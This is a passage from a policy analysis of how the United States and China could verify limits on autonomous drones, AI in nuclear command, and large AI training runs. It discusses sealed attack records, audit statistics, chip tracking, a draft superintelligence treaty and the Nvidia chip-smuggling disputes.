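| Starting with subjects far from weapons | Beijing | China could name a military use that it would give up |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Any leading power would probably restrict its best technology, so the chip controls are partly a product of rivalry, but Washington chose to issue new controls on the day Trump left to see Xi. Similarly, any country in second place would be suspicious of limits, but China chose to propose a weapons ban so narrow that it would hardly affect its own forces.

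The obstacles that only one government creates are easier to remove. Washington could stop announcing chip rules just before summits, and Beijing could publish a list of military decisions that it would never leave to software. Neither would have to give up a weapon or a chip to do so. The two obstacles that come from rivalry would remain, because they depend on what each side thinks it could gain by cheating. Even with goodwill, deterring cheating on a weapon worth 4 points would require a one-in-three chance of getting caught.

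## Checking limits on weapons and nuclear command

Inspectors can check a ban on an object more easily than a ban on a way of using it. An inspector who finds a banned missile has found a violation. But whether an armed drone waits for an operator's command depends on software that the owner can change later, so an inspector learns very little about compliance from finding the drone.

Banning every armed drone would avoid this problem. Altmann, a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, explains in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that inspectors can see the bays, mounts or barrels that bombs and guns need. But he thinks it is too late for such a ban, because about 40 countries already own armed drones and won't give them up soon. A realistic agreement would let armies keep remote-controlled drones and require a person to control each attack.

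The wording of that rule affects what inspectors have to prove. The CCW GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 defines autonomous weapons as those that "can" act alone. If the rule bans weapons on that definition, inspectors would have to show that a drone's software contains no autonomous setting. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, call this "virtually impossible". A rule about what happens in each attack is more promising, because a person who gives an order can leave evidence of it.

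### Why states refuse inspectors

States often refuse more intrusive inspection even when they have no violation to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring has to reveal enough that a state would expect to be caught cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would gain more by using what it has learned, in a war or an arms race, than by keeping the agreement. If detecting cheating takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, both sides keep arming, even though both would be better off with a deal.

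A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a country will comply only if cheating carries at least a one-in-three chance of detection. Spies alone provide a 10 percent chance, and each drone base opened to inspectors adds 5 percentage points, so inspectors need to see five bases. But if seeing four would teach a rival enough to find the drones and jam their radio links, the country will open three at most, and the chance of detection will reach only 25 percent. An inspection method that revealed less at each base could save the agreement, even without more trust between the two sides.

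Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed the weapons and also protected him. The United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow the regime, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

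Between the world wars, naval powers could agree to limit battleships because spies could watch the shipyards. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, since civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Britain didn't want inspectors because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the minister in charge of the navy worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard".

In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities anywhere and at any time, then concluded it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty became possible after negotiators narrowed the inspections and found a sensor that revealed little about permitted missiles.

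Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, so the cases show that the trade-off has blocked some important agreements, but not how often it does. The reasoning also applies well to drones. An inspector at a drone base could learn how many drones it has, which frequencies they use and how well they resist jamming. This would help an enemy in the first week of a war.

### Why drones are a hard case

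Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, identify two features of a technology that affect how severe this trade-off is. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. If the two look alike, inspectors need to see more. The second is integration, or how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, an inspector who looks at one weapon also learns about many others.

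Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, counting some more than once because they changed over time, which made 29 cases. In five cases the technology was widespread and its military version was hard to tell apart from the civilian one, a combination they call a "dead zone". These were drones since 2006, cyber weapons, space technology since 1970, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

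American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, but such limits were hard to check because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. Inspections might have settled the matter, but the Reagan administration decided they could reveal too much about American satellites.

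Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Yet states accept intrusive inspections, which Vaynman and Volpe attribute to nuclear technology's isolation from other technology. Inspectors at a West German reactor could learn a lot about reactors while learning almost nothing about West German tanks.

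Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 cases as strong support for their theory, but this is their own rating, and their evidence for a dead zone comes from only five cases. The absence of a treaty on motor vehicles is also weak evidence, since few governments would have wanted one anyway. Their conclusion that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges" goes further than their data, which leave out technologies that only improve other weapons, as much military AI does.

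For autonomous weapons, the theory overstates one difficulty of inspection and understates another. A drone with a warhead is plainly military, so inspectors are unlikely to mistake it for a farmer's crop sprayer. But they also have to tell a permitted setting from a banned one on the same military drone, and Vaynman and Volpe didn't measure how hard that is. The best method would provide evidence about who ordered an attack while revealing almost nothing else about the drone.

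### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed such a method in 2013, and Altmann updated it in 2024. It checks attacks after they happen:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. Software turns this recording into a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the recording.
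3. A "glass box", so called because everyone knows how it works, stores the hash and the time. The army keeps the recording.
4. A second glass box on the drone notes when the weapon fired. It also receives the hash over the radio link, which shows that the drone was in contact with that control station.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes from time to time.
6. Months later, the organisation asks for the recording of a particular attack and computes the hash again. If the two match, nobody has edited the recording.

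A hash reveals nothing about the data it was made from. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words in the King James Version become a string of 64 characters from which nobody could recover the text. The method therefore handles the trade-off better than base inspections do. Altmann expects it to cost little, because armies already record their remote-controlled attacks.

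The database would give a thief more than the "strings of gibberish" Gubrud and Altmann describe, because it would also contain the time of every attack. An enemy could use those times to work out how many attacks an army can carry out in a night and when it starts to run short of drones. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns about this kind of leak from the monitoring of computing, and adds that the monitored side has to consider what future AI might infer from data it hands over today.

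Jamming is a bigger problem. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that armies want autonomy partly because it lets drones work where the signal is lost. A drone that picks a target while out of contact would have no approval to record, so the system would correctly show a violation. But if an operator properly approved a target and lost the link a second later, before the hash reached the drone, the records would make a lawful attack look suspicious.

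Many drones also destroy themselves when they attack, along with the box. Altmann suggests that these drones send their data to the control station just before impact, but the army under suspicion would then hold all the evidence.

The method is also slow. Altmann would wait until a recording no longer matters to the fighting, perhaps for months but not much more than a year. The war in Ukraine has lasted more than four years, and footage of how operators find targets would be useful to an enemy for much of that time. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defense secretary, whose standard was that verification should reveal a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Sealed records would often be opened too late to meet that standard, although the prospect of exposure might still discourage a commander from breaking the rules.

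States have moved away from requiring such records. In September 2026 they dropped the traceability requirement from the Geneva text. The ICRC (2026) had supported it as part of implementing the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

### What an audit of 50 attacks can find

Suppose an army logs 1,000 drone attacks in a year, and 20 of them had no human approval. Inspectors choose 50 records at random. The chance that the first attack they check had approval is 980 in 1,000. If it did, the chance for the next is 979 in 999, and so on. Multiplying all 50 fractions gives a 35.5 percent chance that the inspectors miss every violation, so they have just under a 65 percent chance of finding at least one.

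That chance is high for reading only one record in twenty. It also exceeds the one-in-three or one-in-two chance needed to deter cheating in the simple game between the two powers. To get a 95 percent chance, inspectors would have to read about 140 records, which is still manageable.

But the calculation assumes the army logged every attack honestly. The table shows what happens if it leaves some unapproved attacks out of the log.

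| Unapproved attacks left out | Unapproved attacks still in the log | Chance that an audit of 50 finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 65% |
| 10 | 10 | 41% |
| 15 | 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% |

If the army hides 15 of the 20 attacks, the chance that inspectors find a violation falls below one third. If it hides all 20, they could read every remaining record and still find nothing. A larger sample therefore helps only if the army has left some violations in the records.

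The hashes don't solve this, because they only prove that a recording hasn't changed since the army sealed it. An army could fly some unregistered drones without glass boxes. It could also log an unapproved attack with a staged recording of an officer pressing a button, and the hash would still match.

Nuclear inspectors have had the same trouble. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recounts that international safeguards, especially before the 1990s, concentrated on the sites countries had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. All of the weapons programmes involved were discovered or ended before they produced a bomb, so there was time to correct the mistake, but there might be much less time with drones.

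The best remedy is for inspectors to compile their own list of attacks. They could collect wreckage, satellite pictures, victims' reports and videos posted online, choose 50 attacks from these, and check whether each one is in the log. If 20 of the 1,000 attacks are missing from the log, the chance of picking at least one of them is again just under 65 percent. This works only if the hidden attacks are as likely as the others to leave evidence, and an army that wanted to cheat would probably do it at night, far from anyone who could film the attack.

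Engineers also can't decide whether a 65 percent chance is enough. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which would have needed inspectors to check. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly ask for 140 records when the other side offers 50, and then for 500.

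### Inspecting the software

Altmann dismisses inspecting a drone's software in advance, because armies would find it too intrusive and could replace the software the next day. Mittelsteadt tries to answer both objections.

To make inspection less intrusive, Mittelsteadt proposes dividing a drone's systems into two kinds of zone. Inspectors could read the code in "verification zones", such as the weapons-release system. "Quarantine zones", such as the navigation system, would stay secret, and inspectors would assume that they contain AI. A checkpoint between the zones would control which instructions get through. It might let the navigation system pass on a target's coordinates but block it from sending the command to fire, which could come only from a person. Inspectors would have to understand one short piece of code instead of the whole drone.

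To detect later changes, inspectors could keep a hash of the code they had read and compare it with a new one on the next visit. They could also attach a sensor that picks up the faint radio waves from the electronics, which change when the software does. Mittelsteadt cites research funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, in which a similar technique detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. But these signals can also be affected by power lines, ageing circuits and radar jammers, which are common in war zones.

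A more ordinary weakness of hashes is that soldiers update software for good reasons. If an army changes its drones' code every two weeks to keep up with enemy jamming, the hash will change too, and inspectors will know only that the code is different. To keep checking that the drones comply, they would have to inspect the new code every two weeks.

Mittelsteadt also suggests looking for AI chips, the specialised processors that run AI quickly. But ordinary processors can run AI too, though more slowly, and may be enough for a small drone. A permitted drone might also use an AI chip to steer or to steady its camera.

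No army has built its drones around zones like these, and Mittelsteadt presents the ideas as a starting point for engineers. The ideas suit a large, expensive aircraft that stays in service for twenty years better than a cheap drone that lasts one flight. Even on the large aircraft, a checkpoint would show only that a person sent the command to fire, and that person might have spent two seconds on the decision. The sealed recordings would at least show how long the operator looked.

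### Tests, doctrine and investigations

An autonomous weapon needs a lot of testing in its autonomous mode to work well in battle, and Gubrud and Altmann expect large tests to be hard to hide. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* they propose routine inspections of the places where armies develop, test, make and store such weapons, along with national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence). Altmann would also require states to let observers watch military exercises, as European states have done with conventional forces.

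Observers could ask for a drone's radio link to be cut halfway through an attack. If the drone turned back, that would show the army at least has software that requires a person. If it went on to choose a target and hit it, the observers would have found a violation. The army could still load different software the next day and do much of its autonomous testing in computer simulations. It could also test very similar software openly on missile defences, which both Gubrud and Altmann would exempt.

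A published doctrine is much easier to obtain. The US directive on autonomous weapons, for example, specifies which weapons need senior review. Journalists and foreign governments can compare what doctrine requires of officers with leaks and battlefield reports, but the doctrine alone doesn't show whether officers follow it.

Doctrines are also hard to compare when governments mean different things by the same words. According to Reaching Critical Will, the US delegation in Geneva said in 2025 that states interpreted "human control" and similar terms differently.

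In June 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, published scenarios about how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR)*, 2026). It might help if American and Chinese officers each wrote down what they would do in ten such cases, such as when a drone loses contact after its operator has approved a target, and then exchanged answers. This wouldn't verify compliance, but they would learn whether they disagree about the rule before either side accuses the other of breaking it.

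Investigators can also look for signs of autonomy after a suspicious attack. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person and swarms that would need an unrealistic number of operators. If 200 drones each hit a different target within a minute, and an operator can approve one target every 20 seconds, the army would need about 67 operators to approve every target. Intelligence agencies might be able to tell whether the army had that many.

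The army could reply that a commander had approved all 200 targets in advance as one group, which might be a complete defence under the 2026 expert text. To test that claim, investigators would need the army's own records from before the attack, so they would again depend on the sealed recordings.

Used together, these methods could make a large programme of secret autonomous attacks risky for the army that tried it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) takes a similar view, that verification is challenging for any software-based weapon but possible by a variety of methods. However, the methods described here would probably miss a small programme kept in reserve for a major war. This gap matters most between the United States and China, because each would worry more about thousands of drones switching to autonomous mode on the first day of a war over Taiwan than about a few unapproved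 attacks in peacetime.

### Nuclear command

No nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect its launch system. An inspector who learned how a launch order travels from the leader to the missiles would know which communication links to cut first. Civilian reactors could be opened safely because they were isolated from military secrets, but a launch system can't be separated from the secrets an inspection would reveal. Inspections could also give a government a reason to automate more of these links, if it feared losing them in a surprise attack.

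Sealed records are no better for checking limits on nuclear command. They work for drones because there are many attacks to sample and people left to investigate them. A nuclear launch would probably happen only once, and an audit a year later would be of limited use.

A 2023 Lawfare article argued that the United States and China might take a while to agree on the use of AI in nuclear command, because trust was so low and verification so hard. A year later in Lima, Biden and Xi promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. They reached this agreement by leaving out verification, and they did not define "human control".

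A government could therefore keep the promise even if software largely determined what its president chose. The broader American wording, which also covers actions critical to "informing" the decision, might not help much. If software ranked the president's options and omitted the option to wait for more evidence, an analyst might satisfy that wording by glancing at the list and passing it on. A foreign government could not tell that software had written the list.

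More specific promises would at least give officials clear rules to follow. The two governments could promise that an officer will always see the original sensor data as well as the software's conclusion, that a second kind of sensor must confirm an attack before anyone recommends a launch, and that every list of options will include waiting. Each could explain how its procedures meet these rules without revealing how its systems are built. Neither could check the other's explanation, but a vague or contradictory one would give it some reason to doubt that the other was keeping its promises.

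A promise not to automate nuclear launch decisions can survive without inspectors because neither government gains much by breaking it. But a state that doesn't want a weapon needs no agreement to stop it from building one, so if neither government wants to automate its launch decision, the promise may have changed nothing.

The usual answer is that governments change their minds. A leader who comes to fear a strike on the capital may find automatic retaliation attractive, as Soviet leaders did when they built Perimeter. An existing promise wouldn't stop such a leader, but a defence minister or general could cite it as a respectable reason to object. Diplomats could also ask other nuclear powers to adopt the same text.

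Trusting a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons also adds little risk. A government that keeps the promise while its rival secretly breaks it is in more danger of an accidental war, but it would be in that danger without the promise too. By contrast, an army that gave up autonomous drones could lose battles if its enemy kept them, so it needs to know whether the enemy has complied. The main risk of trusting the nuclear promise is that officials might treat the Lima sentence as proof that the problem is under control and stop asking what the other side's warning software does.

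## Checking limits on training and running dangerous models

A limit on training powerful AI models gives inspectors more to look at than a limit on drones or launch orders does. The chips that train the largest models fill buildings that can use as much electricity as a town. Most proposals for restricting dangerous models therefore start with locating the chips.

### Why start with chips

Negotiators would ideally limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a trained model is a file that people can copy. For these reasons, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would limit the amount of computing instead.

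*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. With so few suppliers, a country would for now struggle to build a secret factory for the best chips. But China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

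Computing capacity is usually measured in Nvidia H100 chips, and sixteen of these cost about $500,000 in 2025. A rule that applied only above that capacity would therefore affect very few individuals.

### The procedure

Inspectors would work through four steps:

1. Each country declares its AI chips and the data centres that house them.
2. Inspectors confirm the declaration. They visit the sites, count the chips, compare serial numbers with factory records and leave cameras behind.
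3. They check what the declared chips are doing.
4. They look for chips and sites that nobody declared.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections could begin immediately. They would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory onward, because secret data centres may be hard to find and several smaller ones can train a model together.

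Checking what the chips are doing is harder. One method is "compute accounting". The operator logs every job, and inspectors rerun parts of some jobs on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. Then they add up the chip time that the confirmed jobs used, and work out whether the remaining time would be enough for a forbidden training run.

The lower the limit, the more precise this accounting has to be. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second but averaging 40 percent of that. Over 100 days they provide 24 million chip-hours. If inspectors can't explain 1 million of those hours, about 4 percent, the chips could have done 1.4 × 10^24 operations in that time. That is enough to break a limit of 10^24, but only 1.4 percent of a limit of 10^26.

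Scher and Thiergart also like a cruder method, slowing down the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it and a very slow link to the outside. Training across several groups requires them to exchange huge updates, while answering users' questions mostly requires sending text. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one full update could be 200 gigabytes, which would take almost four and a half hours to send at 100 megabits a second. The same link could carry about 3 million fragments of words every second. Inspectors would have to check the cables but wouldn't need to see any code. However, researchers are developing ways to train models with less communication, which would weaken this method.

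### Six layers, three of them unfinished

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for large-scale computing. Each is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself once fully developed.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make chips log traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Users have to trust the manufacturer, and older chips may need replacing | Strong versions need years of research |
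| Network taps | Record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware | Needs research |
| Sensors | Measure electricity use and the like to estimate how much work the chips did | Needs separate trusted computers for the analysis | Needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations safely | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
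| Interviews | Look for contradictions between what staff members say | People can lie | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Already exists |

The draft treaty cites a 2024 estimate that chip features strong enough to resist a hostile government would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions possible in months. More than a year later, its drafters knew of no significant progress and still considered two to five years realistic. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could take less than two years to design and test a secure processor that sits beside an existing chip. But in July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described methods for monitoring known chips as unfinished. An agreement signed early in 2027 would have to rely mostly on inspectors in data centres, interviews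 and spies.

Several layers help a lot if they fail independently. If each of the six had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would miss only one violation in 64. But a secret data centre with untracked chips would escape all three technical layers at once. The other three would then miss one such violation in eight, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of those three unclear.

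### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The November 2025 draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk and wants governments to halt its development, possibly for decades. It is useful even to people who disagree with the group, because it specifies the numbers, deadlines and institutions that most proposals leave vague.

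Governments would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Some models near the state of the art in August 2025 had already taken more than 10^24 operations to train, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training would be too much.

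Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site and register it. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so an undeclared group could do small experiments but would be very slow at anything banned. If inspectors couldn't tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

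A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. An Executive Council above it would initially have two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Both countries would also run their own verification, which makes sense because neither would rely on a shared staff for its security. The technical body would share information about declared training runs with them. A run in the middle range could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector at the site had both approved it in writing.

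This plan would give each government a lot of power over the other's companies. A Chinese inspector could stop an American company's training run, and an American inspector could do the same in China. The technical body's staff would have supervised access to the companies' training code and data. The proposal acknowledges that it risks leaking sensitive information and would give up the American lead in AI. Washington would refuse it today for those reasons.

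The council's voting rule also looks like a mistake. The council approves challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites, but all its proactive decisions require consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own secret data centre. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

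### Why a fixed limit gets weaker

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations, and each chip can do 10^15 a second but averages 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. One chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 2.9 million days, so a developer with about 29,000 chips could finish in 100 days.

The draft treaty cites an estimate that better methods have cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the same model would need far fewer chips:

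| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |

After two years, training the dangerous model would therefore fall well below a limit fixed at 10^26. To keep prohibiting the model, governments would have to lower the limit to a third of its previous level every year. The restrictions would then apply to more companies each year, including many with harmless projects, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

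Faster chips or a longer training run would further reduce the number of chips needed. With 10,000 chips, a developer could complete the original run in about 290 days. A single design advance can also greatly reduce the operations required. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut them by a factor of about seven.

The drafters would slow this down by restricting research into better training methods. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think they are necessary here. They think thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to do this research. Inspectors would interview these people and check that approved training runs used only methods on an approved list.

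*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a government could get around this plan by developing a forbidden method in a small secret data centre. Inspectors might catch the government if it later used the method on large monitored clusters, but not if it kept that training secret too. Governments would also be asking scientists to stop publishing and teaching some of their work. That would be hard to enforce in a democracy, and a dictatorship could easily abuse it.

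### Finding secret data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and concluded that as limits fall, finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size, so satellites can usually find it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a 100-chip site fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test they cite, software for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

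In the illustrative calculation, the dangerous model needs fewer than 10,000 chips after one year. Finding them would then depend less on satellites and more on sales records, informants and spies.

The research group Epoch AI has used existing records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and another 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that many of the rest can be traced too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a million chips would be enough for more than thirty of the 29,000-chip training runs.

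Those figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Intelligence agencies can probably do better than researchers using public sources, but how much better is secret. A government might therefore be confident that its rival is complying and still be unable to show its own parliament why.

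### What chip monitoring can't show

Monitoring chips doesn't address dangerous models that are already public. By the drafters' count, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them. The draft concedes that governments can't stop people from using these released models, and it would only prevent large modifications to them.

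Small modifications to a model, known as fine-tuning, would fall below the draft's thresholds. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter and each fragment of text. Fine-tuning a model with 30 billion parameters on 10,000 examples of 5,000 fragments each would take about 9 × 10^18 operations, less than a thousandth of the lowest threshold. Eight chips could do it in under an hour. An army could adapt a public model for military planning with a job this small, and inspectors would have no reason to check it.

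It is also hard to check what a permitted model will be used for. Inspectors might confirm that a company trained an image model exactly as it declared, without learning whether the customer plans a civilian or military use. The draft would also give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites such as military data centres. Governments would insist on this restriction, but prohibited military uses are most likely at these sites.

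Inspectors could still check compliance with some rules about a model's abilities. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to address any serious risk before releasing it widely. Verification could show that a developer tested the same model it released, not a less dangerous version. The tests themselves are less reliable, because scientists still have trouble measuring many dangerous abilities.

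Supervising a model that is already running is harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model's weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring that site closely. This isn't possible for a model that anyone can download. The drafters worried less about people running existing models, because those available in August 2025 didn't seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgement needs revisiting.

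### Location checks and the H20 dispute

Members of both parties in Congress have already proposed one part of this system, to stop smugglers from taking American chips to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

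One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it must be within 400 kilometres of that server, because the signal has to go there and back. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but not invasive, and on-site inspections as established but invasive.

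The location check depends on a secret key that identifies the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia would pass the check.

Chinese officials saw the American proposals as a threat. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator pointed to American calls to put tracking in exported chips but published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against adding tracking features.

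Nvidia replied within days that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", which it said would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying this because it wanted to keep selling to China. But its security argument is sound, since hackers might learn to use any off switch that the US government can use.

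The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, with a requirement that the Commerce Department study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It was still pending in early December, when several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

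By then Nvidia had moved closer to Congress's position. On November 30, it announced that specialist AI chip rental companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool is software on the customer's servers that sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It isn't a locator built into the chip and can't switch the chip off (World Journal, *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*). It covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia has not said how it would punish customers who refuse to use it (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

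A hundred thousand chips is only about half a percent of the number Epoch AI counted. Smugglers are also unlikely to install the tool, although a chip that stopped reporting would attract attention.

On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a supply chain in which the chips reach "our customers' customers' customer". He also said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting chips, after some inspections of shipments were blocked (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China.

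If a company can lose track of its own products while its government is pressing it to find them, two rival governments shouldn't expect a complete register within 120 days.

Nvidia said in August 2026 that it had sold only a few of its H200 chips in China because the Chinese government restricts purchases, according to Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*. American location checks would therefore mostly affect smuggled chips and chips in third countries. They would also miss the growing number of chips that China makes itself.

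### What design could both sides trust?

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that export controls are a good place to test tools for later AI agreements. They probably are for engineers, but China is first encountering these tools as a way to keep chips out of the country, with an American company collecting the data for American officials. Chinese negotiators may find it hard to accept the same tools later as neutral, just as the United States would if Huawei offered to monitor data centres in Texas.

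A device that both sides could accept should probably only report. The draft treaty allows remote off switches that the Executive Council could use only with American and Chinese consent, and Baker and colleagues similarly want several parties to approve any use of such tools. But requiring both governments' consent to use an official switch won't much reassure a government that fears a hidden backdoor. It would be easier to leave the switch out and have inspectors disconnect the power if both governments agree.

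The device should also be separate from the chip. Each country could then keep buying chips from its own suppliers, and experts from both countries could examine one simple device instead of hundreds of chip designs. Engineers could publish the design, manufacture a batch and let each side take some apart. If 10 devices in a batch of 200 contained something hidden, a country that examined 40 at random would have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of them. Its experts would still have to recognise what was hidden, and Baker and colleagues describe how to check finished hardware against its design as an open research problem.

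*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), presented at a leading machine-learning conference, proposes a way to avoid part of that problem by recording the data that passes between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, without a processor that both sides have to trust. The recordings would provide raw evidence for other checks. The method isn't designed to find undeclared chips, and inspectors would still need a way to compare the recordings with declared work without exposing trade secrets.

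Slow connections between groups of chips may be the easiest technical measure to accept, because they need no secret key and give nobody remote access. The United States and China could each try them, along with electricity meters, in one civilian data centre and invite the other's engineers to look for ways around them. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and attempts to defeat the equipment. A trial would not commit either government to a limit on training, and both would learn how much an inspection reveals before deciding whether to allow one at their best laboratories.

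## Judging whether promises will hold and responding to breaches

Inspectors are unlikely to check American and Chinese data centres soon, so each government has to judge the other's promises partly by how well it kept earlier ones. Both keep lists of the other's failures. The US State Department publishes an annual compliance report, which faults several other countries and finds the United States in compliance. China's Foreign Ministry tends to reply by naming agreements the United States has abandoned.

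Lists of broken promises don't help a negotiator much unless they include the exact words of each promise, the evidence of a breach, and whether the other side had kept its own part. Some of the best-known cases look quite different with those details.

### China's record

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its own companies an advantage. The agreement didn't cover ordinary espionage. Hackers had recently stolen the records of more than 20 million people from the US government's personnel office, and American officials blamed China, but a repeat of that theft wouldn't have broken the agreement.

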